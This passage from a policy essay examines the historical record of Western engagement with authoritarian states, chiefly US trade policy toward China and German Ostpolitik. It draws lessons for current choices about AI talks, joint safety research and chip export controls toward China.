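# What the record of trading with authoritarian states says about engaging China on AI

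## What does it mean to bet that engagement will change a rival?

Engagement is the policy of widening trade, talks or scientific contact with a rival state in order to influence what it does. Western governments have practised it for more than half a century. From the early 1970s West Germany built up ties with the communist governments of Eastern Europe, and German politicians later applied the idea to Russia under the slogan *Wandel durch Handel*, "change through trade". The United States opened diplomatic relations with China in 1979 and spent most of the next four decades drawing it into world markets and international institutions. Governments now face a similar choice about whether to engage China on artificial intelligence (AI), a field in which China and the United States are rivals and the two leading powers.

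In *Terms of Engagement*, the foreign-policy scholars Haass and O'Sullivan (2000) reserved the word "engagement" for strategies that depend heavily on positive incentives, such as export credits, lower tariffs, access to technology, diplomatic recognition and student exchanges. They did so because the United States arguably "engages" other countries all the time simply by dealing with them. The political scientists Kahler and Kastner (2006), in *Strategic Uses of Economic Interdependence*, used the term for a country expanding its economic ties with an adversary in order to change the adversary's behavior. The same shipment of soybeans can therefore be ordinary trade or part of an engagement strategy, depending on what the government behind it expects. Most governments expect both profit and influence, and a policy can deliver one without the other.

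### Bets, and what it takes to judge them

A strategic bet is a policy that a government adopts, despite its drawbacks, because it expects the policy to change another state's behaviour but can't be sure that it will. Clinton (2000) made such a bet publicly in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, while asking Congress to give China permanent normal trade relations (standard tariff treatment without further reviews). China was then preparing to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets and enforces trade rules. Clinton said that joining would move China further in the right direction than rejection would, but that it would not create a free society there overnight or guarantee that China would follow global rules.

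The risk was also clear at the time. Clinton himself listed the critics' objections, including that trade would strengthen a country that threatened Taiwan. Haass and O'Sullivan argued more generally that almost any economic incentive adds to a regime's supply of foreign currency, and that even if the regime spends this money on benign purposes, it frees other money for less benign ones.

Clinton's claim depends on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened had the government not adopted the policy. Haass and O'Sullivan relied on one when they wrote in 2000 that China's political system, though still repressive, was far more moderate than it would have been without engagement. They may be right, but nobody can observe a China that the West did not engage, so such claims have to rest on a substitute comparison, such as a similar country that traded less or the same country in an earlier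 period. Critics of engagement need a comparison too. Repression in China today does not show that engagement had no effect, because China might have been more or less repressive without it.

It helps to have a theory of change, a written account of each causal step that should lead from the policy to its result. A believer in the slogan "trade brings freedom" can hold on to it through almost any run of events. Breaking the slogan into steps lets other people check each one, and some steps may fail early enough for a government to notice.

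Bets also differ in what the other side must do to keep the benefit. Under conditionality, the other side loses the benefit if it does not take stated actions. In the 1994 agreement with North Korea, for example, the United States promised economic and political incentives in return for restraints on North Korea's nuclear programme. Unconditional engagement offers the benefit without expecting a specific act in return. According to Haass and O'Sullivan, it usually works through a country's private sector and civil society, while conditional engagement deals with the government.

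Many real policies combine a contract with a bet that engagement will change the rival. China had to make large economic concessions to enter the WTO, including cutting many tariffs by half or more over five years. Clinton's bill required no comparable concessions on censorship or the jailing of dissidents. For those, the policy relied on the hope that the economic contract would lead to political change.

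Haass and O'Sullivan warned that a one-off payment gives the other side a reason to come back and ask for more, while a benefit delivered over time, such as the regular fuel oil shipments to North Korea in the late 1990s, gives it a reason to keep its word.

### Three aims that people run together

When someone says that engagement with a country "worked" or "failed", they may have any of these in mind:

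- Changing how the state governs at home. The usual hope is political liberalization: wider freedom of speech, association and religion and more limits on the state, whether or not competitive elections follow.
- Changing the state's external conduct, which is how it acts toward other states and in international institutions.
- Managing a danger that both sides share, such as an accidental nuclear war. Neither side has to become freer or friendlier for this to succeed.

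Evidence about one kind of change may be nearly worthless as evidence about another. Clinton reported in 2000 that the vast majority of China's 900,000 villages now held local elections. Even a generous reading of that fact about government at home would not have helped anyone forecast China's conduct at sea. Later in the decade, its claims in the East and South China Seas brought new tension with its neighbours, as the China scholars deLisle and Goldstein (2021) recount in *Rivalry and Security in a New Era for US-China Relations*.

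A country can change how it behaves abroad without changing its politics at home. DeLisle and Goldstein note that China joined almost every major global treaty, on subjects from trade and nuclear proliferation to the law of the sea. The notable exception was the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which covers free speech and fair trials. Anyone who judged China by the number of treaties it joined would have concluded that the country had transformed, but would have missed most of what mattered to a Chinese dissident.

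Détente, the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union around 1970, is the awkward example of cooperation on shared dangers. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger offered the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev political and economic incentives in exchange for limits on weapons. Haass and O'Sullivan thought the Soviets kept the bargain partly because Brezhnev had consolidated his power and could control criticism of it at home. If they are right, the absence of liberalization helped the two countries cooperate on a common danger.

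The aims also differ in difficulty. Haass and O'Sullivan argued that engagement works best with modest goals, meaning ones the regime does not see as a threat to its survival. Loosening a ruling party's grip on power is far from modest, though they credited engagement with some successes there. Because the test depends on how a regime sees its own position, one government may accept a request that another would find intolerable. South Africa and Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons with outside encouragement, but Iran and Iraq would not drop their weapons programmes, presumably, the two scholars thought, because their leaders believed they needed such weapons to survive. Whether a limit on advanced AI would be a modest goal for China likewise depends on how its leaders see their position, as well as on the limit itself.

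### From trade to change, step by step

The classic argument that trade will change how an authoritarian state governs runs as follows:

1. Trade raises incomes and brings people into contact with the outside world.
2. New groups, such as business owners and employees of private firms, gain interests of their own and information that the state does not control.
3. These groups press for political change.
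4. The regime yields.

The Council on Foreign Relations' teaching collection *Primary Sources from Post-Cold War Engagement with China* presents Clinton's address as the clearest statement of his version. Clinton said that people with the power to realize their dreams "will demand a greater say", which is the move from step 2 to step 3. He also described a mechanism that the chain leaves out. State firms had supplied Chinese citizens with jobs, housing, schools and clinics, which made the firms a large source of the Communist Party's power. As foreign competition drove people out of those firms, the Party would have fewer ways to control their lives and so would be less able to refuse their demands.

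Each step is a separate claim, so confidence in the whole sequence should be lower than confidence in any one step. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each step an 80 percent chance of happening once the previous one has happened. The chance that all four happen is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. The bet could still be worth making. But a rise in incomes, which is the easiest change to measure and usually the first to appear, confirms only step 1, not the other three.

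The argument depends most on step 4 but offers the least support for it. A government under pressure can yield, but it can also arrest people, or give a little ground to keep the rest. Clinton's own example shows how hard it is to tell these responses apart. After protests in the industrial city of Shenyang, the local authorities let citizens vote in limited elections in which the Party still chose the candidates. A Party official explained that "in order to improve social control" the masses had to have a say. Clinton predicted that the official would find he could not put the genie of freedom back in the bottle, but the official evidently expected the elections to strengthen the Party's control. The facts available on the day of the vote were consistent with both views.

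A second common causal chain does not require the regime to loosen its grip at home. A state gains from trade, and its leaders avoid conflict because a war or serious crisis would destroy those gains. Christensen (2024), a political scientist at Columbia University, argues that production networks spread across many countries have been a force for peace in East Asia, and that economic interdependence has helped to deter war there. This chain holds only if leaders value the gains from trade more than whatever they would be fighting for.

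Kahler and Kastner distinguish this kind of policy, in which interdependence acts as a constraint, from policies that try to change what the other state wants. If trade stops, a state that held back only to protect its profits loses its reason to do so, while a state whose goals had changed might keep holding back. American officials also hoped for some change in what China wanted. deLisle and Goldstein describe an expectation that membership in international bodies would socialize China into supporting rules it had at first accepted for convenience.

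People often join the two chains with the theory that democracies rarely fight one another. On that view, liberalization at home makes peaceful conduct abroad more likely. The theory needs its own evidence, and it can also count against trade. Kim points out in *Twenty Years' Crisis* that liberal thinkers who trust in economic interdependence favour trading with an authoritarian state, while those who trust in peace among democracies have grounds to oppose enriching an oppressive one.

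### What engagement on AI would involve

The present debate is about a kind of software and a kind of hardware. The software is the AI model, a program that developers train instead of writing line by line. They start with a huge set of adjustable numbers, run the program on text, images and practice problems, and use an automatic procedure to change the numbers until the results improve. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so last year's frontier model may no longer be one.

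AI chips do the enormous amount of arithmetic needed to train such a model. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, a chip is generally smaller than a postage stamp and has billions of components that store, move and process data. AI chips are built to do many simple calculations at once, and developers link thousands of them in data centres. American rules sort these chips mainly by how much calculation they can do and how fast they can move data to and from their memory.

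Governments control chips because the same hardware can serve a hospital, a weapons designer or a company training a frontier model. Advanced chips are also easier to stop than software or know-how, which can cross a border unnoticed, because they come from a small number of factories and travel as freight. Export controls are rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods, here mainly AI chips and the machines that make them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes how American controls have widened "in fits and starts" since October 2022 to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power that frontier models need. But a company can also rent chips in another country. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, responded with *Addressing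 Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which restricts chip sales to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

One of the three strategies toward China now under consideration is official talks on AI safety, in which the two governments discuss the dangers of advanced models and how to handle them. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the current dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding. He also said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other.

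In joint safety research, scientists from both countries work on ways to test AI models and keep them under human control. Supporters hope that Chinese developers will adopt safety methods that Chinese scientists helped to create.

Under looser chip controls, the United States sells China some advanced chips that it previously withheld. Supporters expect Chinese companies that build on American hardware to keep depending on it, which would give Washington some influence over them.

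Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1, and talks between private experts without official authority Track 2. Only Track 1 participants can commit their states to something, but Track 2 participants can often speak more freely. Joint research is usually closer to Track 2.

These strategies do not all make the same bet. Talks and joint research mostly address a shared danger, so the record of trade and political liberalization bears on them only indirectly. Talks may also be useful for gathering intelligence, even if they never change a Chinese decision. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former officials' view that the talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

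Chip sales come closest to the old trade argument, especially the part that works through dependence. Yet the conditions of sale apply to companies and are not tied to anything the Chinese government does about AI safety, its neighbours or its citizens. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for licences to export the Nvidia H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. Exporters must show, among other things, that American customers will not face delays and that shipments to China will not exceed half of what they ship to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its own users, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, defended the sales on the ground that they would "strengthen the American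 technology ecosystem", which could happen without any change in China.

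## What did the United States predict about trade with China, and what happened?

In 1993 President Bill Clinton set human rights conditions that China had to meet by a fixed date to keep its ordinary tariff rates in the American market. A year later he dropped the conditions and let China keep the rates. He and his successors continued to predict that trade would help to change China, but they no longer gave a date or a way to tell whether the prediction had come true.

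### The year of conditions

China's right to ordinary tariff rates, then known as most-favoured-nation (MFN) status, came up for renewal every year. A 1974 law, the Jackson-Vanik amendment, denied those rates to state-run economies that restricted emigration, unless the president waived the requirement. Presidents waived it for China every year from 1980 (Dumbaugh 1998, *China's Most-Favored-Nation (MFN) Status*). The president had to recommend each waiver by 3 June, and Congress could then block it with a joint resolution.

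Renewal of China's trade status was nearly automatic until the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989. The House of Representatives voted to withdraw the status in 1990, 1991 and 1992, but the Senate never did. Both chambers passed bills attaching human rights conditions to renewal, and President George H. W. Bush vetoed two of them in 1992. The House voted to override both vetoes, but the Senate fell short of the required two-thirds, voting 60 to 38 and then 59 to 40.

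Clinton then imposed conditions himself. Under the order he signed on 28 May 1993, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *Executive Order 12850*, the Secretary of State could not recommend renewal unless it would promote free emigration and China was complying with a 1992 agreement on prison labour. The Secretary also had to judge whether China had made "overall, significant progress" on five other matters:

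- taking steps to adhere to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights
- releasing, and accounting for, people jailed for peacefully expressing their beliefs
- treating prisoners humanely, for example by letting humanitarian organizations into prisons
- protecting Tibet's religious and cultural heritage
- allowing foreign radio and television broadcasts into China

The recommendation was due before 3 June 1994. A week before the deadline, Clinton (1994) announced in *The President's News Conference* that China had not made the overall progress the order required, but that he would renew its status anyway and stop tying trade to human rights. He said the threat had led China to settle all the outstanding emigration cases, agree on a procedure for disputes over prison labour, release some important dissidents and give information about Tibetan prisoners for the first time. But he thought the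 threat had achieved all it could. He argued that Chinese leaders would resist even steps they thought right if they looked like surrender to American pressure, and that no other country had joined the effort.

The Harvard political scientist Johnston (2019) writes in *The Failures of the ‘Failure of Engagement’ with China* that linking trade to human rights failed to bring any improvement, which seems too strong because prisoners were released. Still, Clinton had an obvious motive to talk up small concessions on the day he gave up asking for larger ones. The episode is also a weak test of conditionality, because China kept the benefit without meeting the conditions, and its leaders may have guessed that it would. GAO's *International Trade* warned in 1994 that ending MFN status could damage American economic and security interests. It also said it was unclear how renewing the status without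 progress would affect the credibility of later American initiatives. An American official quoted by the American Institute in Taiwan said in 1997 that the stick had been "as blunt as it was big", because using it threatened to destroy the relationship it was meant to improve.

At the 1994 news conference, a reporter asked Clinton what timetable and standards he would use to decide whether the policy needed changing. He gave neither, and said he wanted a human rights agenda "not hobbled by timetables which may be artificial". He did predict that the new approach would achieve more for human rights than the old one would have, but nobody could check this because the old approach had just ended.

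The annual review of China's trade status continued after the conditions ended. Opponents of that status forced a House vote every year from 1993 to 1998 and lost every time. In 2000 Congress granted China permanent normal trade relations, but only once China joined the WTO, so President George W. Bush still had to seek an annual renewal in June 2001, as *Bush Supports Renewing Normal Trade Relations with China* records. After China joined that December, presidents no longer had to defend the policy each year to keep it. Congress had set up a commission to report annually on human rights in China, but its findings did not affect tariffs.

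### What officials predicted

A week before Chinese President Jiang Zemin visited Washington in October 1997, Clinton named the international arrangements he thought engagement should draw China into (Clinton, 1997, *Remarks to the Asia Society and the United States-China Education Foundation Board*). They fall into six areas: security partnerships; open trade; arms control; joint action against terrorism, crime and drugs; environmental protection; and human rights.

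Clinton built the speech around six "profound" American interests, from stability in Asia to greenhouse gases, and human rights was not among them. He put it at the end of the sentence summing up the six, as something that progress on them would help bring about. For most of the areas, he described where China stood at the time, which gives later readers a baseline, but he didn't say how much it should change by any given date.

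Clinton was confident about Chinese society, saying that the more ideas spread, the more people would expect to think for themselves and take part, and the harder it would be for their government to stop them. He was more careful about the government, saying that China would choose its own destiny and that change might not come as quickly as Americans would like. His officials made the same distinction in speeches that Johnston has collected. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told a Senate committee in June 1997 that political progress would be "gradual, at best, and is by no means inevitable". But earlier that year Clinton had said of the growth of liberty in China, "I just think it's inevitable", and compared it with the fall of the Berlin Wall.

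The 2000 campaign for permanent normal trade relations also mixed confident predictions with caveats. In his March speech at the Nitze School, Clinton said economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand" in the knowledge economy. In the next sentence, he said WTO membership did not guarantee that China would choose political reform. He joked that the Chinese government's attempt to control the Internet was like "trying to nail Jell-O to the wall". The Chinese Communist Party has since built a censorship system that covers more than a billion users.

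On other days he hedged more. A week earlier he had told employees of an Internet firm that nobody knew what China would be like in 20 years, according to *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate* (2000). After the House passed the bill in May, Clinton (2000) said that trade alone would not bring freedom to China or peace to the world. In a New York speech excerpted in *Clinton Links Passage of China PNTR with U.S. Security*, he called the economic side a "100 to nothing deal" for the United States. He said that the moral and security arguments mattered far more to him, but that on these he could offer only "a chance".

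His economic forecasts also came with dates. Negotiators had set a schedule for tariff cuts but not for political change. In the Nitze School speech, he said China would end tariffs on information technology products by 2005 and pass 20 million Internet addresses within the year. In 1997 he had cited a projection that China would be the world's second-largest trading nation by 2020. China overtook the United States in goods trade in 2013.

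George W. Bush made the causal claim more directly than Clinton. In November 1999, as a presidential candidate, he said that economic freedom creates habits of liberty, and that these create expectations of democracy. He added "there are no guarantees", and then "time is on our side". He hedged in his policy as well as his wording. Extracts from the same speech in Disarmament Diplomacy's *George W Bush On Foreign Policy* (1999) show that he also wanted strong alliances around China, so that it would be "unthreatened, but not unchecked". In at least one statement in June 2001, he left out this caution. People in totalitarian countries, he said in remarks on the White House's *Free Speech* page, "taste freedom in the economy" and then begin to ask for religious freedom, free speech and the vote.

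In *Whither China*, Robert Zoellick (2005), Bush's Deputy Secretary of State, gave the policy a new aim. He said that the effort to bring China into international institutions had "succeeded remarkably well", and that the next task was to make China a "responsible stakeholder", a country that helped to sustain the system it had joined. He named several places to look for evidence, including the theft of intellectual property, North Korea, Darfur and above all Iran's nuclear programme, which he said would reveal how serious China was about non-proliferation. These are closer to usable indicators than anything in Clinton's 1997 speech, though Zoellick attached no dates to them. He also said that closed politics "cannot be a permanent feature of Chinese society" because it was not sustainable, but this prediction had no deadline, so it could never be proved wrong.

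### The charge that engagement failed

In May 2000, before Congress had finished voting on permanent normal trade relations with China, Representative Nancy Pelosi called the existing policy a "total failure" in a speech reproduced in *Pelosi Challenges Clinton Administration Claims on China Trade*. Some official evidence supported her view. At a U.S. Senate hearing a month earlier, one speaker quoted the State Department's finding that China's human rights record had "deteriorated markedly" during 1999.

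In *The China Fantasy* (2007), James Mann, a journalist who had covered China for years, described a "soothing scenario", in which trade brings political liberalization and then democracy, and an "upheaval scenario", in which China collapses. He thought Americans were neglecting a third possibility. He asked what would follow if China, 25 or 30 years on, were richer, stronger and open to the world, yet still under a one-party regime that repressed organized dissent. Sinocism's *Interview with James Mann on engagement and US-China relations* reprints the passage.

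The China scholar David Lampton answered Mann in 2007 in *What's Your China Fantasy?* (Lampton and Mann, 2007). Lampton said that gradual political opening had always been a long-term expectation, "not a guarantee", and that engagement served many American interests, of which democratization might not be the most important. He also pointed out that China had already become less of a proliferation danger and that its people had far more room to run their own lives than under Mao Zedong. He granted that Mann's fear of a growing middle class without political rights was not unreasonable.

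A decade later, opinion had shifted toward Mann's view. The political scientist Andrew Nathan wrote in 2017 that Mann's prediction had "turned out to be true". In January 2018 the US Trade Representative, who leads American trade negotiations, said that the United States had "erred in supporting China's entry into the WTO", as quoted in Cato Unbound's *Perhaps No One Lost China* (2018).

The best-known criticism of the policy came from two people who had worked on it: Kurt Campbell, who had been the State Department's senior official for East Asia under President Obama, and Ely Ratner, who had advised Vice President Biden. In *The China Reckoning*, Campbell and Ratner (2018) argued that Washington had put too much faith in its power to shape China, and that engagement had brought neither political nor economic openness. They also argued, as summarized in ChinaFile's *Is American Policy toward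 China Due for a ‘Reckoning’?*, that China had not accepted a security order led by the United States.

Aaron Friedberg, a Princeton scholar who had advised Vice President Dick Cheney, put most weight on that last point. In *What Does It Take for China to Be a "Responsible Stakeholder"?* (2006), he had praised Zoellick's speech as conceptually innovative. He told a House committee in February 2018 that China was "quite clearly a revisionist power" that sought to change important parts of the existing order. In his 2022 book *Getting China Wrong*, he argued that Western governments had underestimated how determined the Party was to stay in power and how skilfully it would use trade to do so.

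### Johnston's defence

Johnston's 2019 article is the most careful reply. He breaks the charge of failure into three claims and disputes each one.

Johnston begins with China's conduct abroad. He denies that there is a single American-led liberal order for China to reject, as critics say it does. Sovereignty, trade, arms, the environment and political rights each have their own set of rules, and these sometimes conflict. China strongly supports the United Nations and the norm of sovereignty, gives moderate support to the trading system, and opposes the rules on political rights. Calling it simply "revisionist" lumps together positions that should be judged separately.

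He then returns to Clinton's 1997 list and concludes that in five of the six areas engagement "has been associated with" greater Chinese support for international norms and institutions. He gives the most evidence on trade. China's official tariffs were much lower than in the 1990s, and the largest drop came after it joined the WTO. (The average tariff fell from about 15 percent when it joined to about 7.5 percent by the late 2010s.) Progress on other barriers was mixed. On the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's measures of how easily goods pass through customs, China improved on five of eleven indicators between 2015 and 2017, got worse on two and did not change on four. Its free-trade agreements with other countries grew deeper over time. Johnston also acknowledges technology theft, opaque regulation and weak protection of intellectual property.

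The sixth area is human rights. He finds essentially no change in freedom of speech, assembly, and political and religious belief over the years of engagement, and considerable regression under Xi Jinping, most obviously the mass internment of Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people in north-west China. He bases this on V-Dem, a research project that scores political systems using answers from thousands of country experts. He concedes that, by Clinton's own criterion, one could call engagement a failure on human rights.

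But he denies that American officials had promised anything else. He thinks they predicted that Chinese society would become more liberal, but left open whether the government would respond, since that depended on the Party's interests and on outside pressure. He cites veterans of the policy such as Chas Freeman, who recalled that it aimed almost entirely at China's external behaviour. He thinks the prediction about society has held up fairly well. Surveys find that educated young city-dwellers, employees of joint ventures and people with experience of the outside world tend to be more liberal and less nationalistic than other Chinese people.

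Last, he asks the critics what they think would have happened otherwise.

### How well the defence holds

Johnston is right that "inexorable" is a caricature of what most officials usually said. He is less convincing when he says that they "generally did not deviate" from the cautious version during the early 2000 campaign. Clinton used the word "inevitably" about political empowerment in a March speech from that campaign, and Johnston cites the speech in a footnote without quoting the line. His claim that officials cared little about political change is also hard to reconcile with Clinton's statement that the moral and security arguments mattered more to him than the economic ones. Officials' private goals may have been modest, but Congress voted on the basis of the public ones.

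The survey evidence compares groups of people at one moment, so it can't show how much trade changed anyone. Young graduates who are already liberal may be more likely to study abroad or look for jobs at foreign companies. Even if openness caused the whole difference, that would support only the middle part of the causal chain, in which new groups acquire new views, and the Party has shown that it can govern people who hold those views.

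Johnston first says it would be "problematic" to claim that China was *less* open to trade, or *less* committed to arms control, counterterrorism and cutting greenhouse gases, than in 1997. He then claims *greater* support in five areas, which doesn't follow, because China's support could have stayed the same. He also names only four areas in that passage, so the fifth must be security partnerships. He treats China's militarized claims in the South China Sea as outside Clinton's list. But Clinton warned in the same speech about territorial disputes that could flare into crises, and said he wanted China to be a force for security and cooperation in Asia. A critic could fairly count the South China Sea under the first heading on Clinton's list, which would reduce the five areas to four.

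Then there is the matter of cause. "Associated with" is an honest phrase, and it leaves open whether engagement produced the change. Three of the areas give reasons for doubt or for a narrower claim:

- China was already joining arms control treaties before the policy that Johnston is defending began. He dates engagement from the mid to late 1990s. Clinton, in 1997, credited China with joining the main nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties over the previous decade, which includes the cold years after Tiananmen.
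- The tariff cuts, as part of the price of WTO membership, show that China will bargain for something it wants. They say little about whether contact with the West changed its preferences.
- On the environment China had strong reasons of its own. Clinton noted that pollution had made respiratory disease the country's leading health problem.

Johnston's evidence stops in 2019, and several of the areas have looked different since. The table compares his judgments with the starting points Clinton described and with more recent events.

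| Area | Clinton's starting point, 1997 | Johnston, 2019 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security partnerships | China had helped to persuade North Korea to freeze its nuclear programme | Strong support for the UN; an outlier in the South China Sea | China and Russia vetoed new UN sanctions on North Korea in 2022. Verdict: worse |
| Open trade | Outside the WTO, with poor access for foreign goods | Moderate support; tariffs far lower | Tariffs stayed low, but China curbed Australian imports in 2020 and rare earth exports in 2025. Verdict: mixed, and worse than in 2019 |
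| Arms control | Member of the main treaties; some troubling arms sales | No less supportive than in 1997 | China remains in the treaties, but its nuclear arsenal has grown fast and it suspended arms control talks with Washington in 2024. Verdict: disputed |
| Terrorism, crime and drugs | Close cooperation on people-smuggling; a tough line on drugs | No less committed to counterterrorism | China halted counternarcotics work with Washington in 2022 and later resumed it. Verdict: intermittent |
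| Environment | Fastest-growing source of greenhouse gases | No less committed than in 1997 | China set its first target for an absolute cut in emissions in 2025, while remaining the largest emitter. Verdict: better on pledges, worse on tonnage |
| Human rights | Leaders had "stifled political dissent" | No change, then regression | Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020; V-Dem classes China as a closed autocracy. Verdict: worse |

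Security has changed the most. Clinton's best example of Chinese help in 1997 was North Korea, but China has since used its veto against the United States on that issue. The record on arms control depends on the measure. China participates in as many arms control agreements as it did in 2019, but the US Defense Department estimated that its nuclear stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads in 2024. None of the treaties China has joined limits that number. On trade, the US Trade Representative's annual reports to Congress have continued to describe China's compliance with WTO rules as poor, though a Chinese importer still pays far lower tariffs than in 1997.

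The assessment also depends on the starting year. China in the 2020s is still more open to trade and more committed to limiting greenhouse gases than it was in 1997, but its record on security and rights appears to have worsened since Xi took power in 2012.

### Weights and missing histories

Even if Johnston was right in 2019 to count five areas as better and one, human rights, as worse, the overall balance depends on how much weight each area gets. If human rights has a weight of *w* and the other five areas share the rest, gains minus losses equal (1 − *w*) − *w*, or 1 − 2*w*. With equal weights, *w* is one-sixth and the balance is two-thirds, but if human rights gets more than half the total weight, the balance is negative on the same facts. Johnston complains in a footnote that critics such as Campbell and Ratner accept the mixed picture and then weight its parts arbitrarily. They may,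 but a tally of "five of six" also has weights, which are equal only because nobody chose them. Anyone who now counts security and arms control as worse has three areas better and three worse, which gives a balance of zero even with equal weights.

Critics can show that a *prediction* failed by looking at China, but to call the *policy* a mistake they need to explain what would have happened without it, and Johnston is right that few have done so. They imply that the United States would be safer today if it had begun to arm and organize against China two decades sooner. Johnston offers a darker alternative, in which a nuclear-armed China under the same Party, shut out of world markets, might have mobilized against the United States, pressed Taiwan harder and helped North Korea and Iran toward nuclear weapons. Neither history is absurd. But Johnston also needs to show what would have happened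 without engagement, since he credits the policy with much of the liberalizing of Chinese attitudes.

Both stories may also overstate Washington's influence. Clinton said in 2000 that China would join the WTO however Congress voted, and that the vote would decide only whether Americans shared in the benefits. If the United States held back, European and Asian firms would take its place. China might then have cut the same tariffs, grown a little more slowly and kept much the same politics. In that case, the vote on permanent normal trade relations had less effect, good or bad, than its supporters and critics have claimed. Comparisons across many countries can reduce this uncertainty somewhat, but they can't show what China would have done if the vote had failed.

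### Forecasts with no finishing line

One prominent forecast from the period, by Henry Rowen, a public policy scholar at Stanford University, did specify a date, a measure and a threshold. Rowen had noticed that every country with an income above $8,000 per person (in 1995 prices, adjusted for the cost of living), apart from those living off oil, rated at least "Partly Free" on the scale of Freedom House, an American organization that grades political rights and civil liberties each year. In 1996 he predicted that China would turn democratic by about 2015. In 2007 his *When Will the Chinese People Be Free?* restated the forecast precisely, predicting that if education and the economy kept growing, China would edge into "Partly Free" by 2015 and reach "Free" by 2025.

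China's economy grew past Rowen's income threshold, but Freedom House rated the country "Not Free" in 2015 and again in 2025. The economic half of the forecast came true and the political half did not, a clearer result than the official speeches can provide. The scholar Minxin Pei had warned at the time, in *How Will China Democratize?*, that it was premature to name a timeframe. He thought it more fruitful to ask how China might become free than when, given the Party's will and skill in holding on to power. His caution was sound, but a theory about how change happens is hard to refute without a date. A forecast that misses its date can be given a new one, but at least the change is visible. *The Longest March* (2018) reran Rowen's model and put the earliest date for democracy at 2030 to 2035.

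American officials never took that risk after 1994. Clinton's list gave baselines but set no targets, and the tests on Zoellick's list had no deadlines. Supporters of the policy can therefore say in any year that the change is still coming, and critics can call it a failure at any time, as Pelosi did before China joined the WTO. Lampton wrote in 2007 that it would not take decades to see whether he or Mann was right. Most readers have since sided with Mann, though his question, taken literally, was about China in 2032 to 2037.

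## Did trade change other authoritarian states, and did conditions matter?

China is only one case. Others include Germany's dealings with the Soviet bloc and later with Russia, the export economies of South Korea and Taiwan, and the countries that reformed in order to join the European Union (EU). In some of these cases, Western governments set conditions besides trading, and sometimes enforced them.

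### What Egon Bahr proposed

The slogan "change through trade" goes back to Egon Bahr, who doubted that trade could change a communist regime. Bahr worked for Willy Brandt, then mayor of West Berlin. In July 1963, two years after East Germany built the Berlin Wall, he gave a speech in Tutzing, Bavaria, titled *Change through Rapprochement* (Bahr, 1963). He wanted as much trade with the East as security allowed, but he said that no communist regime "can let its character be changed by economic relations", least of all one as shaky as East Germany's.

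Bahr saw the Wall as a sign of the East German regime's anxiety and urge for self-preservation. He thought that if West Germany gave up its policy of free elections or nothing, and trade made daily life in the East easier, tension there would fall and the rulers might feel safe enough to loosen the border. He expected a ruling party to give ground only once it felt secure in power, whereas Clinton later expected trade to weaken the Chinese Communist Party's hold on people's lives.

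He also thought that nothing could happen in East Germany without Moscow's approval. Brandt made the same point that day in *Speech at the Tutzing Academy, 15 July 1963* (Willy Brandt Biography), saying that the German question could be solved only with the Soviet Union, not against it.

### Pipes for gas

Brandt became chancellor in 1969 and turned the idea into a policy known as *Ostpolitik* ("eastern policy"). Between 1970 and 1972 his government signed treaties with Moscow, Warsaw and East Berlin in which it accepted Europe's post-war borders in practice, without giving up the aim of reunification.

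Trade accompanied diplomacy. Under contracts signed in February 1970, West German industry supplied 1.2 million tonnes of large steel pipe, West German banks lent the Soviet Union the money to buy it, and the Soviet Union sold West Germany natural gas for 20 years. The gas began to arrive in 1973. In the early 1980s, European firms agreed to help build a much bigger pipeline from Siberia. The Reagan administration warned that Europe would become dependent on Soviet gas, and the West German government answered that it would make up no more than about 30 percent of the country's gas supply. The administration imposed sanctions on the pipeline's suppliers but lifted them within months.

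The Soviet Union supplied gas reliably, but the trade did not noticeably restrain its conduct abroad. It invaded Afghanistan in 1979 and pressed Poland's rulers to crush the Solidarity trade union in 1981.

West Germany won concessions from East Germany mostly by paying for them. It bought the freedom of more than 30,000 political prisoners between 1963 and 1989. After it guaranteed bank loans of nearly two billion marks in 1983 and 1984, East Germany took down the automatic guns on its border fence and let more people leave. The concessions were small and specific, and none of them endangered the regime.

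Defenders of the policy think it helped to end the Cold War. An obituary of Bahr archived by News Sniffer credits him with helping to pave the way for reunification, and in a 2017 speech the German foreign minister praised a pragmatic rapprochement that kept reunification as its goal (Auswärtiges Amt, 2017). Their case is reasonable. By accepting the borders, West Germany weakened the fear of German revenge that Soviet and Polish leaders had used to justify their alliance. Better relations also made possible the 1975 Helsinki agreement, and dissidents across the bloc then quoted its human rights clauses at their own governments.

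But the loans also helped to keep East Germany solvent, and events contradicted part of Bahr's theory. He had called it an illusion that economic trouble might bring down the regime, and had said that the only attainable changes were ones the regime itself made. In 1989 a deeply indebted government lost control of the streets and fell. He was right that Moscow mattered, since both the peaceful outcome and reunification needed Mikhail Gorbachev's consent. It is hard to say how much West German policy shaped Gorbachev's choices, compared with Soviet economic decline or Solidarity's example. The policy probably helped by making a united Germany less frightening to him, but that is much less than causing the collapse.

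### From rapprochement to trade

After 1990 German politicians applied the policy to Russia, but now expected trade itself to change the country. In 2007 Frank-Walter Steinmeier, then foreign minister, argued for tying Russian and European interests together so closely that Russia would become more like its partners.

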